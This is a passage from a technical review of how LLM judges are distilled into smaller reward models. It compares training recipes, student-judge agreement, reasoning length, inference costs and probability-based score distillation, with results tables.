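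| With edited pairs as well | 76.8 | 58.8 | 34.6 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| With language modelling as well | 79.5 | 61.1 | 32.2 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o itself | 82.4 | 67.6 | 48.2 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The edited pairs nearly halved the style bonus, bringing it close to GPT-4o's, and left the effect of quality unchanged. Language modelling strengthened the effect of quality but brought back some of the style bonus. The full recipe cut the gap to the judge from 12.1 points to 2.9 on RewardBench, but only from 11.7 to 6.5 on RM-Bench. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the RewardBench scores rose in the same order, from 71.8 to 75.7, 78.7 and 80.2, and the style bonus fell more gradually, from 1.06 to 0.77.

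Some of the gain credited to edited pairs may come from having more data, because the researchers added these pairs to the original ones, which could almost double the training set. But more pairs of the original kind would probably not have halved the style bonus, since the plain student's bonus was slightly larger after 10,000 prompts than after 1,000.

The recipe helps most when prompts are scarce. With 1,000 prompts, GPT-4o's student scored 76.1 on RewardBench, compared with 50.3 for the student trained on bare verdicts and 70.3 for one trained on ten times as many bare verdicts. Qwen3-14B's student scored 76.4 with the recipe, so the two judges' students were nearly equal, although they had differed widely when trained on bare verdicts at this size. The recipe reduces the judge's labelling work by less than the number of prompts suggests, because the judge also has to write an answer,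 a diagnosis and a correction for each prompt.

### Higher accuracy or closer agreement?

Zhou and colleagues measure all of these gains in accuracy and never compare a student's verdicts with its judge's. The accuracies still put bounds on how often the two agree, and the bounds are tighter for individual sections of RewardBench than for the overall average.

| Section | GPT-4o | Bare verdicts, 10,000 prompts | Full recipe, 10,000 prompts | Full recipe, 1,000 prompts |
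|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| Chat Hard | 70.7 | 37.7 | 51.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 69.3 | 84.1 | 83.8 |
| Reasoning | 75.1 | 81.0 | 87.4 | 68.6 |
| Average | 82.4 | 70.3 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Possible disagreement with GPT-4o | | 15 to 47% | 9 to 38% | 6 to 42% |

The full recipe lowers both limits, which suggests closer copying, but the ranges overlap too much to prove it. On Chat Hard and Safety, the student's accuracy moved closer to GPT-4o's. On Reasoning, the student was already more accurate than GPT-4o and its lead grew, so part of its higher average must come from disagreeing with the judge more often. The student trained on 1,000 prompts is 3.4 points less accurate than the one trained on 10,000, but its section scores are closer to GPT-4o's overall.

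The recipe is also likely to raise accuracy more than agreement with the judge, because the label on an edited pair comes from knowing which answer the judge corrected, not from a blind verdict. This is an advantage for most developers, but it makes the RewardBench score a poor measure of how closely the student copies the judge. A different source of labels can even produce a higher score. Huang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on labels from small programs beat one trained on labels from GPT-4 on RewardBench.

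### Size, reasoning and criteria

The best direct evidence on agreement comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models as students on labels from gpt-oss-120b. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha between student and judge, multiplied by 100, for students that grade one answer at a time.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From 4B to 8B, learning to reason by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | 86.0 |
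| From 4B to 8B, imitating the judge's reasoning first | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| Adding the judge's reasoning text, 4B student | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| Adding the judge's reasoning text, 8B student | 86.0 | 89.3 |
| Adding the judge's criteria, untrained 14B model | 41.7 | 60.9 |
| Adding the judge's criteria, trained 14B student that doesn't reason | 87.8 | 89.7 |

Using a larger student and training it on the judge's reasoning seem to work best together. Doubling the student's size added less than a point when it learned only from the judge's marks, but more than three points when it also learned from the judge's reasoning. The 4B student gained almost nothing from the reasoning text, perhaps because it couldn't follow the judge's arguments well enough to reproduce them. With 738 test answers, differences of a point or less could easily be chance.

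Another result suggests that small students use reasoning poorly. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3B student to write critiques like GPT-4o's before scoring. It scored 64.2 on RewardBench, six points below the student trained on verdicts alone. When the student was given GPT-4o's own critiques instead, the score rose to 75.4. But this defeats the purpose of distillation, because the judge has to critique every new answer.

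The criteria in the Liu study take less computation to supply, because the judge runs once per prompt instead of once per answer. For each prompt, gpt-oss-120b lists what a good answer should contain, and the student reads the list alongside every answer to that prompt. The criteria helped the untrained model by 19 points and the trained student by only two, so training on the judge's marks had already taught the student most of what the criteria convey. A scalar student could read such a list too, but Liu and colleagues tested only students that reply in words.

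Liu and colleagues also varied how long the judge reasoned in the examples that the 8B student imitated.

| Reasoning effort | Average length of the student's reasoning | Agreement (alpha × 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.88 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 85.99 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.34 |

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. The first 157 extra tokens raised agreement by six points, and the next 780 raised it by about three. The low-effort student did worse than the trained 14B student that doesn't reason (87.8), so a little reasoning is not necessarily better than none. Training data may explain part of the gap. For the low-effort student, the researchers kept only examples where the judge gave the same mark at low and high effort. This left 125,000 examples, against about 165,000 for the other students, and probably removed many of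 the difficult ones.

The students in these tests learned by imitating finished reasoning from the judge, which may not prepare them for their own mistakes. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, describe an alternative called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the reasoning and the teacher grades every token. If the student gave a token probability p and the teacher would have given it probability q, the training signal is

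log q − log p

For a token with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, the signal is +1.6, so the student becomes more likely to write it. If the two probabilities are swapped, the signal is −1.6. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives only one reward for the whole text, based on whether the final verdict was right.

Su and colleagues used three teachers, specialised in mathematics, code and safety. They could also include written criteria in a teacher's prompt but not in the student's, so that the student would learn to apply them without a longer prompt. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the method scored about 5% higher in relative terms than reinforcement learning on the mixed data. The teachers were the same size as the student and had learned from verdicts known to be correct, so the study doesn't test compression. It also reports accuracy instead of agreement with the teachers.

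### What a reasoning student costs

A scalar student reads the prompt and answer in one pass and outputs a number. If the prompt and answer total 600 tokens, the high-effort student reads the same 600 and then writes 982 more, so it does about 2.6 times as much arithmetic in total. The delay grows far more than that, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time.

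During reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 GPUs to train the assistant and another 32 to run the reasoning student that supplied the reward, for about 120 hours. Comparing answers in pairs took roughly six times longer on the same hardware, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers per prompt.

Shorter reasoning is one way to save money. The medium-effort student wrote a fifth as much as the high-effort one, and its alpha was about three points lower. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes another way, in which the model first produces several outputs in parallel and reasons at length only if they disagree. The paper reports much lower costs with no loss of accuracy. A developer's savings would depend on how many of the assistant's answers are easy to judge.

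### Distilling the result of the reasoning

A student may be able to learn what the judge concludes from its reasoning without writing any reasoning itself. Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Reward*, tested this on images that a model generated from text prompts. Their 27-billion-parameter judge first reasons about an image, then gives a probability to each score on a five-point scale. Their 9-billion-parameter student learns to output the same probabilities immediately.

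If q(s) is the judge's probability for score s and p(s) is the student's, the loss for one image is

loss = Σ q(s) log [q(s) / p(s)]

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the student's probabilities match the judge's. The judge's probabilities carry more information than a single score. Suppose the judge gives one image a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives another image 30%, 60% and 10%. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.2 and 3.8, so a student that learns the probabilities can rank the first image higher. In use, the student outputs the average score as its reward, so it works like a scalar reward model.

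Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs of images for the same prompt, using human scores as the reference.

| Model | Learned from | Accuracy | Tokens written per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B judge | Human scores, with reasoning | 89.6% | (reasons first) |
| 9B student | The judge's score probabilities | 88.6% | 1 |
| 9B | Human scores, with reasoning | 84.0% | about 750 |
| 9B | The judge's feedback on its own reasoning | 83.1% | about 750 |
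| 9B | Human scores, no reasoning | 74.6% | 1 |

The student scores within a point of a judge three times its size while writing only a single token. It also beats the 9B model that learned to reason from the judge's token-by-token feedback, the method used in *RM-OPD*. Jin and colleagues suggest that a 9B model's reasoning isn't good enough for that feedback to improve, but that the model can learn the final scores directly.

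The experiment doesn't show how much the probabilities contributed. The two models that write one token differ by 14 points, but one learned from single human scores and the other from the judge's probabilities, so both the source and the form of the labels changed. A third 9B model, trained on the judge's average scores as plain numbers, would separate the two effects.

The researchers had also trained this judge on human scores from the same annotation process as the test set, which gave it an advantage over an ordinary prompted model. Without that training, the judge would be less accurate, so its student would have a lower accuracy to match. The method isn't specific to images, and Jin and colleagues suggest using it for text too. A developer would need access to the judge's probabilities, or enough repeated runs to estimate them.

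Like most of these studies, this one doesn't include how often the student agrees with its judge. With accuracies of 89.6% and 88.6%, the two models could agree on anywhere from 78% to 99% of the image pairs, and would agree on about 81% if their errors were independent. Comparing their scores on the test images would give the exact figure without any new human labels.
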